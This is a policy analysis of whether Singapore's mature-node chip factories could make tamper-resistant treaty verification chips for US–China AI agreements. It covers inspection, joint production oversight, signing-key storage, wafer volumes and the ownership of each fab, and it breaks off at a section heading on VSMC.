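# Singapore as a host for making AI treaty verification chips

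## What verification chips are and what their host country must provide

A verification chip, or treaty chip, is a computer chip designed to produce or protect evidence that a state is keeping an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers have proposed such chips for agreements that do not yet exist, usually between the United States and China. Each country would accept the evidence only if it believed that the other had not tampered with the chip, and that belief depends partly on where the chip came from. A treaty fab is a factory, or a separate line within one, that makes verification chips under rules the treaty parties have agreed. The host state is the country where the fab is located.

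Singapore is one candidate because it has several working chip factories that use older processes and a long record of dealing with both the United States and China. Whether that would be enough depends on what the chips must do and how someone might corrupt them.

### Why an agreement might need its own chips

A state may well break an agreement on AI if it sees an advantage in doing so. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that such agreements need ways to detect violations. Computing hardware is the obvious thing to monitor because AI chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to police.

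Counting chips reveals little about whether a country is complying with a treaty, because the same processors that run a permitted model can train a forbidden one. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that a satellite can show roughly how large a data centre is but not what its chips are computing. Verifying compliance therefore requires some evidence from inside the building.

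Verification could rely on the AI chips themselves, many of which already have security features. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count this as one of six largely independent layers of verification. Two more layers use separate devices attached to the AI hardware, and the other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are wary of the built-in features because individual researchers on small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies, and engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture. Replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

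Separate devices avoid part of this problem, because engineers can design them for security alone and fit them to AI chips that already exist. Harack and colleagues think that states might design, build and deploy such devices after as little as several months of focused effort. That looks optimistic, because verification chips are still mostly designs. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved technical problems for the same devices, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* gives late 2026 as the expected publication date for the lab's first design profile for governance hardware.

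### A tap and a signing processor

The first of the two devices relevant here is a network tap, which copies data as it passes between computers. In a large AI data centre, thousands of chips work on one job and constantly exchange data, so the traffic contains information about the job. In the protocol that Baker and colleagues sketch, the operator declares what it ran. The taps log a random sample of the traffic, including the small programs that the AI chips execute. Computers that both sides trust then re-run some of those programs and check for mismatches with the declaration.

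The tap has to sample the traffic because there is too much to store in full. A link between servers carries on the order of 100 gigabytes a second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. Links between individual AI chips carry terabytes a second, and some use proprietary technology such as Nvidia's NVLink. Baker and colleagues consider a tap at that level very difficult. A tap placed further from the chips is easier to build but captures less of the traffic. Baker and colleagues also describe the last step, proving from the logs that a cluster ran only the declared code, as unsolved.

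A log is of little use if the operator can edit it, so the second device signs it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits between an AI chip and everything the chip exchanges data with, reads what goes in and out, and signs its records with a private key. A digital signature is a number computed from the record and the key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and any later change to the record makes the check fail. The processor could also condense its records into a single signed statement, for instance that a model's training stayed below an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the model. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips and wipes the key if anyone tries to open it.

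Engineers call the part of the chip that holds the signing key the root of trust, because the chip's other security claims depend on it. Someone who extracted the key could sign false records that would pass the inspecting state's checks.

Harack and colleagues describe a variant that combines the two functions. Network hardware keeps the full traffic for the inspected state and sends the other side only a "commitment", a short string computed from the traffic that fixes its content without revealing it. The inspected state can later disclose the traffic inside a jointly secured data centre, where it must match the commitment. The verification chip does not do the AI computing in any of these arrangements, so it need not match an AI chip's performance.

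### How a chip is made, and where a rival could alter it

*ASSURE* (2020), a paper on protecting chip designs from the factories that make them, describes the usual steps in making a chip. Designers write code that describes what the circuit should do. Software turns this code into a netlist, a list of components and the connections between them, and then into a layout, the geometry that the factory will print. The layout goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The finished chips come back for packaging and testing. Many design firms own no factory because manufacturing costs rose fivefold between the 90-nanometre and 7-nanometre generations.

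The foundry makes many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, which is 300 millimetres across in Singapore's newer factories. Each generation of the manufacturing process is called a "node" and named in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean finer features. In this report, a mature node is 22 nanometres or above, well behind the most advanced nodes.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. If an American factory made the verification chips for China's data centres, Beijing would worry that they contained a hidden function for espionage or sabotage. Washington would worry that chips from a Chinese factory would sign whatever the operator wanted. So neither country's foundries can supply the shared chip without some further assurance.

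Publishing the design removes part of the difficulty. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want designers from mutually distrustful states to justify each choice to one another. They cite speculation that the US National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards. But publishing a design does not stop a factory from departing from it. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) reports tests of more than 60 layouts of three open-source hardware designs against four Trojans that a foundry could insert. Every defence current at the time left the layouts open to attack, and some were useless. Defences may have improved in the seven years since, but the result shows why a negotiator would hesitate to trust chips that a foundry made from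 a vetted design.

### Checking a finished chip

Harack and colleagues think that inspecting the finished product is not enough to verify a leading-edge chip. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and they know of no method that images all of it and leaves it working. Delayering might work, but it destroys the chip, because a laboratory removes the layers one at a time and images each under a microscope. Inspectors also cannot prove that a second chip is identical to the first, so finding no problems in one chip does not clear the rest of the batch.

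Opening a random sample of chips will probably expose cheating that requires thousands of altered chips, but it is a poor defence if one altered chip inside a secure perimeter is enough to leak everything. A stolen or planted signing key is closer to the second case, at least where a few devices guard a whole cluster.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about delayering, which the chip industry already uses to analyse failures and gather evidence in intellectual property disputes. To save time, a laboratory could take many copies of the same chip and strip each down to a different layer, or scan only the security module. They class all this as ambitious and expensive. The design would also have to be checked, because a chip can match its design and still contain a backdoor. Their proposals would make the examination faster, but they do not address the concern Harack and colleagues raise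 about the chips that nobody opens.

Older, simpler chips are easier to inspect. Harack and colleagues say that laboratories can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features, and they cite a study of the circuits in Intel's Pentium. That processor went on sale in 1993, with features more than twenty times as large as 22 nanometres. The practical limit lies somewhere between the Pentium and today's AI chips, and they leave finding it to future research. The industry calls 28-nanometre chips "mature", but it is uncertain whether they could be reliably inspected.

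Chips simple enough for inspectors to check will be slower than more advanced ones, because each new process node has brought large performance gains. Harack and colleagues expect the loss of speed to be greatest for AI chips and the hardware that links them. It would hardly affect a processor that signs records, but it might affect a tap, which has to keep pace with the traffic. Harack and colleagues leave open whether slower but trustworthy parts could do the work, and suggest placing taps only at the boundary of each group of AI chips. They cite calculations by Scher and Thiergart that running a finished model for its users needs very little bandwidth across that boundary. How fine a process the treaty fab would need therefore depends on a decision about the tap's design that nobody has yet made.

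### Building the chips together

If inspecting finished chips is not enough, the parties can watch the chips being made. In mutual verification, both sides check the same hardware, and each can confirm that the other has not altered it. Harack and colleagues argue that advanced chips are difficult to verify unless states build them cooperatively, but that cooperation is least likely at the leading edge. Companies such as the Taiwanese foundry TSMC and the chip designer Nvidia keep their lead partly through trade secrets that joint inspection could expose, and their home governments would treat the exposure as an economic and perhaps a military risk. Verification devices mostly do not need leading-edge chips, and for those that don't, the report briefly mentions cooperative production in "trailing-node" factories, which run older processes. The idea of a treaty fab develops from that mention.

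Aarne and Petrie go further into what joint production would involve:

- Where feasible, the factory's machines would be locked to the agreed design, and a representative of an international body would have to authorise any other.
- Each major bloc would keep someone on site at all times, alongside cameras, access controls and background checks on staff.
- A party other than the manufacturer would test every chip, and chance would decide which testing site each one went to.
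- Finished chips would travel in packaging that shows any attempt to open it, and inspectors would take a small random sample apart.

An attacker would have to defeat several of these measures at once. Aarne and Petrie judge, though not from test results, that even an imperfect version would probably make it easier to attack the devices some other way than through production. Baker and colleagues also list oversight of manufacturing as a complement or an alternative to delayering. Oversight has the advantage of covering every chip on the line, including those that inspectors never open.

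A more recent survey, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), examines the points of attack from design to manufacture and finds that no single countermeasure gives sufficient protection. It recommends several overlapping defences, with the strictest assurance for the chips whose corruption would do the most damage. By that standard, a chip that holds signing keys would need the strictest assurance, while a simple sensor might need less. The survey also argues that neutral third-party verification authorities, together with ways of sharing factory data that protect trade secrets, could help to overcome the industry's secrecy. A neutral authority differs from a neutral country in that it could in principle inspect a factory anywhere, but it would still need the local government to let it in.

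Aarne and Petrie suggest that the blocs could do without a shared factory if each made its own version of the security processor. Every device would contain both versions and lock if their outputs disagreed, so neither side would have to trust the other's chip. In their illustration, the cost might rise from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the price of the AI hardware, and the parties would still need a jointly trusted enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs. Judging by its title, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an April 2026 paper listed on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Publications* page, has a similar aim. If this work succeeds, the case for a treaty fab in any country becomes weaker.

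### The case for a neutral host

The argument for neutral territory comes from a proposal for a related facility. Harack and colleagues want a data centre in which treaty parties can run compliance tests on each other's secret models without being able to copy the data. Each state trusts hardware on its own soil more than hardware elsewhere. The host can limit which people and equipment reach the site, monitor the signals that leave it, and seize it by force as a last resort. Guards from the treaty parties would not change that, just as an embassy's guards could not hold off the host country. Harack and colleagues therefore favour joint physical control by the parties on the territory of a state not strongly aligned with either, which they call "one of the best overall options". They expect the host to gain little or no power from the arrangement, and even less if several countries have such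 a facility.

All of this concerns data centres. Applying it to a chip factory is an inference, and it fits only partly. The basic worry carries over because a host that controls access to a fab can keep inspectors out or let intruders in. But if the agreement collapses, the parties can wipe a data centre's memory, which removes most of the danger. A compromised fab does its harm through chips that have already left, perhaps years earlier, and are now in data centres on both sides. On the other hand, chips made without tampering remain sound even if the host later stops cooperating.

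The claim that hosting confers little power also looks weaker for a fab than for a data centre. A second data centre is a fairly ordinary building project, but a second fab takes years and depends on specialised equipment from a handful of countries, so a sole host could threaten to cut off the supply of new chips. An existing fab also has an owner, other customers and foreign machinery, whereas the parties could build a verification data centre from scratch.

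Harack and colleagues name no candidate country in their case for a neutral data centre, and neither do Aarne and Petrie in their account of supervised production. Singapore's candidacy is an inference from the country's factories and its diplomacy, so the evidence for it has to come from those two areas.

### Five conditions for a host state

The arguments above suggest five conditions by which to judge a host. They are a working test, and a negotiator might weigh them differently.

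First, the host must have factories on its territory that can make the tap and the signing processor. Their manufacturing process must produce chips that are fast enough for the job and have features large enough to inspect. Preferably, the factories can make these chips on a line that can be separated from ordinary production.

The next factor is who controls the factory, which depends on who owns it and which governments can give the owner orders. Locating the factory in a neutral country offers little protection if the owner answers to one of the treaty parties, because that party could order the company to insert a Trojan into the chips.

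Even-handedness depends on how the host state treats the United States and China over time. Each country has to believe that the host is not working for the other, even if it dislikes the host.

The fourth condition is enforcement, meaning that the host must be able and willing to police what crosses its borders and what its companies do. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on preserving governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that they should let chipmaking equipment spread only to jurisdictions likely to comply with a future verification regime. A host that failed to stop illegal shipments of controlled goods through its ports would be a poor choice to safeguard sealed chips and restricted machines.

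The last requirement is resistance to pressure, meaning that the host could refuse if a great power demanded secret access to the production line or its closure. This differs from even-handedness, because a government can treat two rivals fairly for decades and still lack the means to refuse either one.

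## Whether Singapore's fabs could make the chips

Singapore's chip factories can almost certainly make a signing processor. Whether they can make a network tap depends on how fast the traffic is where the tap sits. They cannot make the powerful processors needed to re-run a sample of a data centre's work. A treaty would need very few chips compared with what these factories produce each month, so they could easily fit in the order but would have little commercial reason to rearrange a production line for it.

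### The candidate factories

Three foundries have 300 mm factories in Singapore. The table shows their position in late 2026, with process nodes in nanometres (nm).

| Factory | Processes | Capacity, wafers a month | Main products | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | 40 nm and above, on 300 mm and 200 mm wafers | Unpublished; perhaps 100,000 in 300 mm equivalents | Automotive and other specialised chips | Full production, expanding |
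| UMC Fab 12i | 130 to 40 nm, with 28 and 22 nm in a new building | About 64,000 | Display, connectivity and memory chips; silicon photonics | Production, with the new building still filling up |
| VSMC | 130 to 40 nm | About 44,000 by 2029 | Power, analogue and mixed-signal chips; interposers | Trial output; volume production due in early 2027 |

GlobalFoundries, an American company, probably has the largest site. Its *GF At A Glance* (2026) describes the 300 mm fab there as an automotive specialist that ships 225 products to 26 customers. The brochure gives annual capacities for the company's factories in New York State and Dresden but not for Singapore, so the figure in the table is an estimate. According to iTiger's *GF FY 2025 income tax expense falls to USD 23 million (75%)*, the company shipped 2.3 million 300 mm-equivalent wafers in 2025, and its fabs ran at 86 per cent of capacity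 on average. That implies a worldwide capacity of about 2.7 million wafers a year. New York and Dresden account for 1.25 million of those, so Singapore and a 200 mm factory in Vermont have a combined capacity of about 120,000 wafers a month.

United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese foundry, offers finer processes. UMC (2026) expected capacity at Fab 12i to rise from 172,000 wafers in the second quarter to 192,000 in the third. The increase presumably comes from Phase 3, which UMC completed in 2025. Phase 3 is equipped for 22 nm and 28 nm processes, which UMC called the most advanced foundry processes in Singapore when the building opened. Phase 3 should eventually make 30,000 wafers a month, but the increase amounts to only about 7,000 a month. UMC's capacity table still lists the whole of Fab 12i as 130 to 40 nm, so the site's present output at 22 nm is unclear.

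UMC has little capacity to spare. 黃 (2026) reported in *聯電本業獲利季增近25%！產能利用率衝92% 豪砸32億美元擴產* that UMC's factories worldwide ran at 92 per cent of capacity in the third quarter and that several of its 300 mm fabs were full. The company is also adding a newer product in Singapore, silicon photonics chips, which handle data as light. Mass production began in July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *UMC starts mass production of silicon photonics wafers in Singapore* (2026). Later that month, UMC (2026) announced that it would fit out a fourth building, whose shell already stands, to make more of these chips.

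VisionPower Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (VSMC) is a joint venture between the Taiwanese foundry Vanguard and the Dutch chipmaker NXP. Oh's *VSMC opens US$7.8 billion chip fab in Singapore* (2026) reports that the factory opened on 28 September 2026. It has entered "risk production", the early runs before a process is fully qualified, and volume production should follow in the first quarter of 2027. Evertiq's *VSMC opens its first 12-inch fab in Tampines, Singapore* (2026) reports a yield above 99 per cent for the first sample lot. That is encouraging, but a complex security processor could have a much lower yield than whatever chips VSMC made in that lot.

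VSMC's planned output has fallen by a fifth. When the partners founded the company, NXP (2024) expected 55,000 wafers a month in 2029, and Evertiq's *VSMC marks construction milestone at new wafer fab site in Singapore* still gave that figure in October 2025, but by the fab's opening it was 44,000. One likely reason is demand for interposers, pieces of silicon wiring that connect several chips inside one package. SETN's *才開幕就滿單！世界先進：評估在星國蓋第二座12吋晶圓廠* links interposer production to a change in how VSMC allocates its capacity. It also reports that the first phase has sold out and that more than ten customers are waiting. *VSMC Singapore fab fully booked as VIS weighs Fab 2* (Chen, 2026) reports that VSMC has begun a preliminary evaluation of a second fab.

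Two older factories use 200 mm wafers. Vanguard bought one from GlobalFoundries in 2019, when it could make about 35,000 wafers a month. The other belongs to SSMC, a joint venture between NXP and TSMC, and its finest process is around 140 nm. Neither factory is suitable for making a fast tap, but they could make tamper sensors and perhaps a very simple signing chip, whose large features would make it easier to inspect.

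### What a signing processor needs

Payment cards, passports and computer security modules already contain small processors that store a secret key and sign with it, which is close to what a treaty chip's root of trust must do. Manufacturers have made such chips at 90 nm for years. STMicroelectronics and NXP sell 40 nm versions, and the German company Infineon introduced one at 28 nm in 2022. In 2013 Infineon and GlobalFoundries agreed to produce 40 nm microcontrollers for cars and security products, with production to start in Singapore.

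Even a 130 nm process would probably be adequate. A chip of 25 square millimetres at that node has room for several million logic gates, the basic units of a digital circuit, and a simple 32-bit processor needs fewer than 100,000. Adding 128 kilobytes of working memory would take perhaps five square millimetres. Older chips are easier to inspect, so negotiators have some reason to choose the oldest adequate process.

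The harder choice is how to store the key. Embedded flash memory keeps its contents without power and the chip can rewrite it, but it adds steps to the foundry's process. Flash is common at 40 nm and becomes difficult below 28 nm, where foundries use other types of memory. Tiny fuses on the chip are simpler, but a blown fuse cannot be restored. Fuses therefore suit the sealed enclosure poorly, because it must be able to wipe the key.

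Ordinary working memory with a small battery suits that enclosure better. The key disappears when the power is cut, and any of the Singapore fabs could make the memory. But a flat battery would destroy the key just as an attack would, so the device would need reliable power during shipping and for years afterwards. The device could instead derive the key from microscopic differences between chips each time it starts. No key then remains in memory when the power is off, but such a key is hard to erase permanently because the differences that produce it are still there.

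GlobalFoundries looks like the closest match if the designers want flash, given its work with Infineon. UMC also lists embedded non-volatile memory (memory that keeps its data without power, such as flash) among its technologies, but does not say which of its fabs offer it. It does not appear in VSMC's published plans. VSMC licenses its processes from TSMC, so it would probably need TSMC's agreement to add one with this memory. If the designers use battery-backed memory instead, VSMC could make the chip on the processes it has announced.

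### Where the tap runs into trouble

A tap has to receive data at the full speed of the link, even if it keeps only a small sample. Baker and colleagues consider links between servers that carry about 100 gigabytes (800 gigabits) a second. Current network equipment divides such a link into lanes of 100 gigabits a second or more. Commercial chips at 28 nm typically reached 25 to 28 gigabits a second per lane, and those at 40 nm about half that. A tap made in any Singapore fab therefore could not connect directly to the newest equipment.

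Processing the data after it arrives is less of a problem. Suppose the tap must hash all the traffic, which means condensing it into short fingerprints that change if the data changes. A basic circuit for the common hash function SHA-256 takes 64 clock cycles to process 512 bits. At 500 million cycles a second, it handles 4 gigabits a second, so 200 copies in parallel would keep up with the link. Each copy needs roughly 20,000 gates, so all 200 would cover about two square millimetres at 28 nm. At 130 nm, the gates are about ten times larger and the clock might run at a third of the speed, so the same job would need about 60 square millimetres. That is still possible, but the tap would be much larger and use more power.

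The treaty chip might not have to handle the full speed of the lanes. The tap could sit at the boundary of a group of AI chips, as Harack and colleagues suggest, where the agreement could limit traffic to a slower connection. Chipmakers have built 10-gigabit network ports at 65 nm and 40 nm for more than a decade. The designers could also buy a leading-edge converter chip and place it in front of the treaty chip, and VSMC's interposers might join the two in one package. But the converter would receive the traffic first and could drop or alter what the tap records, so the parties would have to trust a chip that they had not made together.

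Silicon photonics helps with only part of this. A photonic chip from UMC could split off some of the light in an optical fibre and leave the original signal almost undisturbed, but an electronic receiver would still have to turn the light into bits at full speed.

Singapore's fabs are even less able to make chips for bulk analysis, because re-running the logged programs requires something comparable to a modern AI chip. A 28 nm process can produce only limited AI processors. Google used one for its first Tensor Processing Unit in 2015, which could run models but not train them. Its peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic was about a twentieth of that of Nvidia's 2022 H100. Singapore also has no leading-edge fab on the way. It tried to attract one from TSMC, but the company decided not to commit (Ho 2026, *Inside VSMC's Singapore fab*). The parties would have to buy the analysis computers elsewhere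 and protect them by other means, such as keeping them in a jointly guarded building.

### Signatures that will last

Most digital signatures today depend on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve, as the mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994. Nobody is known to have built such a machine, but cryptographers have designed "post-quantum" methods to withstand one.

This matters more for a treaty chip than for a website, which can change its software. A chip that computes signatures in fixed circuits may be stuck with its algorithm for ten years. If the algorithm failed, a state might work out the private key from the public one and forge records without opening the enclosure. An adversary can also copy encrypted logs now and read them after someone breaks the encryption.

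The US standards agency NIST published two post-quantum signature standards in 2024. One of them, ML-DSA, relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its middle security level produces signatures of 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a typical signature based on elliptic curves, the method widely used today. The chip can keep the private key as a 32-byte seed, so key storage doesn't need to grow. Working memory would grow to tens of kilobytes in a straightforward design, which would take up a couple of square millimetres at 130 nm and much less at 28 nm.

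SLH-DSA, the other standard, relies only on hash functions and is the more conservative choice. Its smallest signatures are 7,856 bytes, and each takes about two million hash computations to produce. The basic SHA-256 circuit described above would take around a quarter of a second per signature, which is far too slow for signing every data packet but fine for signing a summary once a minute.

A cautious design would sign each summary with both methods, so a forger would have to break both. It would also need protection against attackers who infer the key from the chip's power consumption, and this protection can multiply the computing work for ML-DSA. None of this requires a leading-edge process, so the new standards do not change which Singapore fabs qualify. In early 2025 the German authorities certified an Infineon security controller that runs ML-KEM, a related standard for exchanging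 keys. The new standards do, however, rule out reusing an older smart-card design whose circuits handle only elliptic curves.

### How many wafers a treaty would need

Baker and colleagues discuss a stock of four million AI chips. One signing processor for each, plus a generous allowance for spares and destructive tests, comes to five million. Suppose each measures 25 square millimetres and 80 per cent of them work. A standard approximation for the number of chip sites on a round wafer is:

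N = πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 2,827 minus 133, or about 2,690 chip sites. About 2,155 of these would be good chips, so making five million would take about 2,320 wafers.

That is about 5 per cent of VSMC's planned monthly output, or 4 per cent under the earlier plan for 55,000 wafers. It is a similar share of Fab 12i's monthly output. A large, difficult tap would take more wafers. At 100 square millimetres and a 60 per cent yield, a wafer gives about 385 good chips, so five million would need 13,000 wafers. That is still less than a third of VSMC's planned monthly output, and a treaty would probably need far fewer taps than signing processors.

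A foundry could therefore make the volume needed, but would earn little from it. UMC's second-quarter revenue was US$2.18 billion on 1.129 million wafers, or roughly US$1,930 per wafer. At that price the order for signing processors would be worth about US$4.5 million, or 0.2 per cent of UMC's revenue for one quarter. A 22 nm wafer would cost more than the average, but not by enough to make the order significant to UMC. A foundry with customers already waiting would have no ordinary business reason to accept inspectors and cameras for such a sum. The treaty parties would have to pay for access and disruption, or the Singapore government would have to persuade the foundry.

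The order is small enough that two inspection teams could plausibly follow all of it. Fabs move wafers in boxes of 25, so the whole order would fill 93 boxes. A wafer usually spends two or three months in a fab and passes through hundreds of steps, so the teams would have to track the boxes for that long. If inspectors wanted another 50,000 chips to take apart, the foundry would need to make only about 23 more wafers.

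### Masks, packaging, tests and keys

Before a fab can start making the wafers, a specialist workshop has to make the masks, the glass plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. A 40 nm chip needs dozens of them. Singapore is not a leading centre for mask-making, so at least some would probably come from abroad.

Importing the masks would not necessarily rule Singapore out. The pattern on a mask is usually four times larger than on the finished chip, and mask-makers already use machines to compare masks with the design files. Unlike delayering, this check is non-destructive, and it covers every chip that the foundry prints from the mask. Both sides could inspect the masks when they arrive in Singapore and seal them between uses. They would still have to make sure that nobody later swapped a mask or changed the chemical treatment of the wafers.

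Packaging and testing are easier to do locally. Singapore has long had companies, including UTAC and STATS ChipPAC, that cut up wafers, enclose the chips and test them. The parties would have to examine who owns these firms as carefully as they examine the foundries. Ordinary tests show whether a chip does what it should, but they are bad at finding a Trojan that stays dormant until it receives a secret signal. Aarne and Petrie's proposal to send each chip to a randomly chosen testing site would also need at least one site outside the manufacturer's control.

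The last step is to give each chip its key, which can happen in any secure room with modest equipment. It would be safer for the chip to generate its own key and reveal only the public half than for an operator to load a key from outside, because somebody might keep a copy. Each party could feed random numbers into the calculation so that neither could predict the result. Both would then sign the public key to register the chip. Singapore could host this step, or the parties could do it where they install the chips.

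The design work that precedes all of this depends heavily on foreign suppliers. GlobalFoundries warns in its annual report for 2025 that it relies on outside design tools and licensed circuit designs, and that export controls on those suppliers could hurt its operations. A treaty chip would also depend on such suppliers unless the parties used only open tools and designs.

### A shared line, a separate line or a research line

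The cheapest arrangement is to run the treaty wafers on an ordinary production line alongside other customers' products. The machines are already there, and years of commercial production have made the process predictable. But the measures Aarne and Petrie propose would be hard to apply. Engineers cannot lock a machine to one design when it switches products many times a day, and other customers would object to foreign inspectors filming their wafers. At VSMC, the process secrets licensed from TSMC would be another reason to object.

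Reserving the fab for a short period would not help much. At 44,000 wafers a month, the whole order would take up less than two days of VSMC's capacity, but the treaty wafers would spend months moving from machine to machine, and keeping other products out for that long would cost the owners far more than the order is worth. Evertiq reported when the partners announced the venture that each would receive capacity in proportion to its stake, so the capacity for the treaty wafers would probably have to come out of one partner's share.

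Automation on a shared line could both protect treaty wafers and expose them to tampering. NXP (2024) described a VSMC fab in which machines carry the wafers and AI helps to manage quality. Fewer people would touch the treaty wafers, but anyone who controlled the software could send a box of wafers to the wrong machine or change a recipe. GlobalFoundries is merging the facilities control centres of five Singapore fabs into one, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries opens AI-based facilities control centre in Singapore* (2026). Robots with cameras and acoustic sensors patrol the site and send it data, and the company plans to extend the system to its factories worldwide. Treaty inspectors would want to know what the robots record near the treaty wafers and who can see it.

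Fab employees are also a risk. GlobalFoundries' annual report mentions minor anti-corruption investigations into suppliers that tried to influence employees at its Singapore site. The company did not consider any of the investigations material, and there is no suggestion of chip tampering. But the suppliers had ordinary commercial motives, and an intelligence agency would have a stronger motive and more money.

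A separate line would solve many of these problems at a much higher price. UMC expects to spend up to US$5 billion on capacity for 30,000 wafers a month, or about US$170,000 per wafer of monthly capacity. VSMC's figures give a similar result. By simple scaling, a line for 1,000 wafers a month would cost about US$170 million. The real cost would be higher, possibly by several times, because even a very small line needs at least one of almost every type of machine. Once the first wafers had come through, the line would finish the order for five million signing processors in under three months and then be mostly idle. The parties might accept that if they wanted a steady supply of replacements and new designs. Used machines would lower the cost, but inspectors would have to check them first.

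Walling off a treaty line and separating its control systems is easier, and could cost less, before a cleanroom fills with equipment. Two suitable projects are at an early stage. UMC is fitting out its fourth building for silicon photonics, and VSMC is still considering a second fab. Neither company has offered space for a treaty line, and a photonics cleanroom would need different machines to make a signing processor. VSMC took 22 months to build its current fab, so a new building would delay an agreement that needed chips quickly.

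The Institute of Microelectronics, part of Singapore's public Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), runs a research line and works on advanced packaging, photonics and sensors. Its advantages as a site for making the chips are that its staff answer to a public body and it has fewer customers whose secrets need protecting. However, it is not a production foundry for 28 nm or 40 nm processors, and turning it into one would mean buying most of a new fab. Research lines also change their equipment and recipes often, whereas inspectors want a stable process. Public ownership is also a drawback, because the institute would depend directly on the host government.

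A*STAR would be more useful for supporting work, such as building prototypes of the tap's optical parts, packaging small batches or providing a laboratory where both sides take sample chips apart. The processors would have to come from one of the commercial foundries. For a first batch, the most practical choice is probably an existing 40 nm or 28 nm process, with a few critical machines reserved for treaty wafers and inspectors following each box of wafers between them. That falls short of the locked line Aarne and Petrie have in mind, but production could start without waiting for a new building.

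## Who owns the fabs and which governments can direct them

All three companies with 300 mm foundries in Singapore have foreign owners. Abu Dhabi's government, for example, controls GlobalFoundries through a sovereign wealth fund. Singapore can regulate what happens inside the fabs, but executives in New York State, Hsinchu and Eindhoven decide what the fabs make and whom they supply.

| | GlobalFoundries | UMC | VSMC |
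|---|---|---|---|
| Main shareholders | Mubadala (Abu Dhabi), about 73% in mid-2026; US government, due to reach about 7% | No controlling shareholder | Vanguard 60%, NXP 40% |
| Headquarters | Malta, New York | Hsinchu, Taiwan | Singapore, with parents in Hsinchu and Eindhoven |
| Stock market listing | Nasdaq | Taiwan and New York | None; Vanguard trades in Taiwan and NXP on Nasdaq |
| Process technology | Mostly its own | Mostly its own | Licensed from TSMC |
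| Home government | United States in practice | Taiwan | Taiwan, and the Netherlands through NXP |

### GlobalFoundries between Abu Dhabi and Washington

Abu Dhabi's fund, Mubadala, has been selling GlobalFoundries shares while the US government has been acquiring them. According to GlobalFoundries' *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), an offering in March would reduce Mubadala's stake from 80.94 to 77.05 per cent. Cleary Gottlieb's *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares* (2026) records that Mubadala sold about US$1.8 billion of shares in May, and EnterpriseAM puts its remaining stake at 73 per cent. In October, Dina (2026) reported in *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%* that, according to the chief executive, the US government's stake would rise from 3 to 7 per cent. If the company issues new shares for this, Mubadala would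 still own about 70 per cent.

The US government's stake in GlobalFoundries gives it little formal power. SiliconANGLE's *GlobalFoundries to receive $300M in federal funding for silicon photonics research* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department was to receive 1 per cent of the company in return for the US$300 million, and NIST (2026) described the stakes from that funding round as minority and non-controlling. Washington has more influence through its contracts with the company. In its annual report for 2025, GlobalFoundries describes a funding agreement worth up to US$1.5 billion that restricts changes of control. The agreement also restricts new manufacturing capacity, joint research and technology licensing in certain countries. The report does not name the countries, but the law behind the funding treats China as a country of concern. If Chinese engineers helped to develop a treaty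 chip with GlobalFoundries, the company might need Washington's permission.

GlobalFoundries is legally a Cayman Islands company, but it has close ties to the American military. The Pentagon's Defense Microelectronics Activity has accredited it as a "Trusted Foundry", a supplier of sensitive chips. It also has agreements with the US government on foreign ownership, control or influence, which keep a foreign shareholder away from classified work. These give Washington formal protection against the majority owner that Beijing does not have. The accreditation concerns American sites, but the same management runs the Singapore operations. According to Li (2026), in *GlobalFoundries 2Q analysis 2/2*, the company often presents itself as a pillar of American chip sovereignty, and this is partly true.

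Singapore has some influence as a lender. GlobalFoundries' *Form 6-K* (2026) lists a loan named after Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), with about US$1.05 billion outstanding at 1.4 per cent interest and repayments until 2041. The loan makes up 94 per cent of the company's long-term debt. GlobalFoundries has pledged property and equipment with a book value of US$2.6 billion to secure its borrowings, presumably mostly this loan. A lender can enforce the terms of its loan but cannot normally choose the fab's managers or customers.

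### UMC and the merger that did not happen

UMC's largest investors hold only a few per cent each. Fab 12i is a branch of UMC rather than a separate Singaporean company, so an order that binds UMC in Taiwan also binds the Singapore fab.

In spring 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that GlobalFoundries and UMC were exploring a merger, which would have created a larger American-based supplier of mature chips. UMC denied that any merger was under way, and the companies were still separate in late 2026. A merger would have put two of Singapore's three 300 mm foundry operators under one management, probably in the United States.

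More recent rumours concern Intel, which is already developing a 12 nm process with UMC. Chang (2026), in *Intel-UMC tie-up talk runs into hard realities of process gaps*, reports speculation that the two might extend their work to a more advanced Intel process. An analyst in the article doubts they will, because of the technology gap and Intel's need for its own capacity. Such cooperation would not by itself change who owns Fab 12i.

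### VSMC's chain back to TSMC

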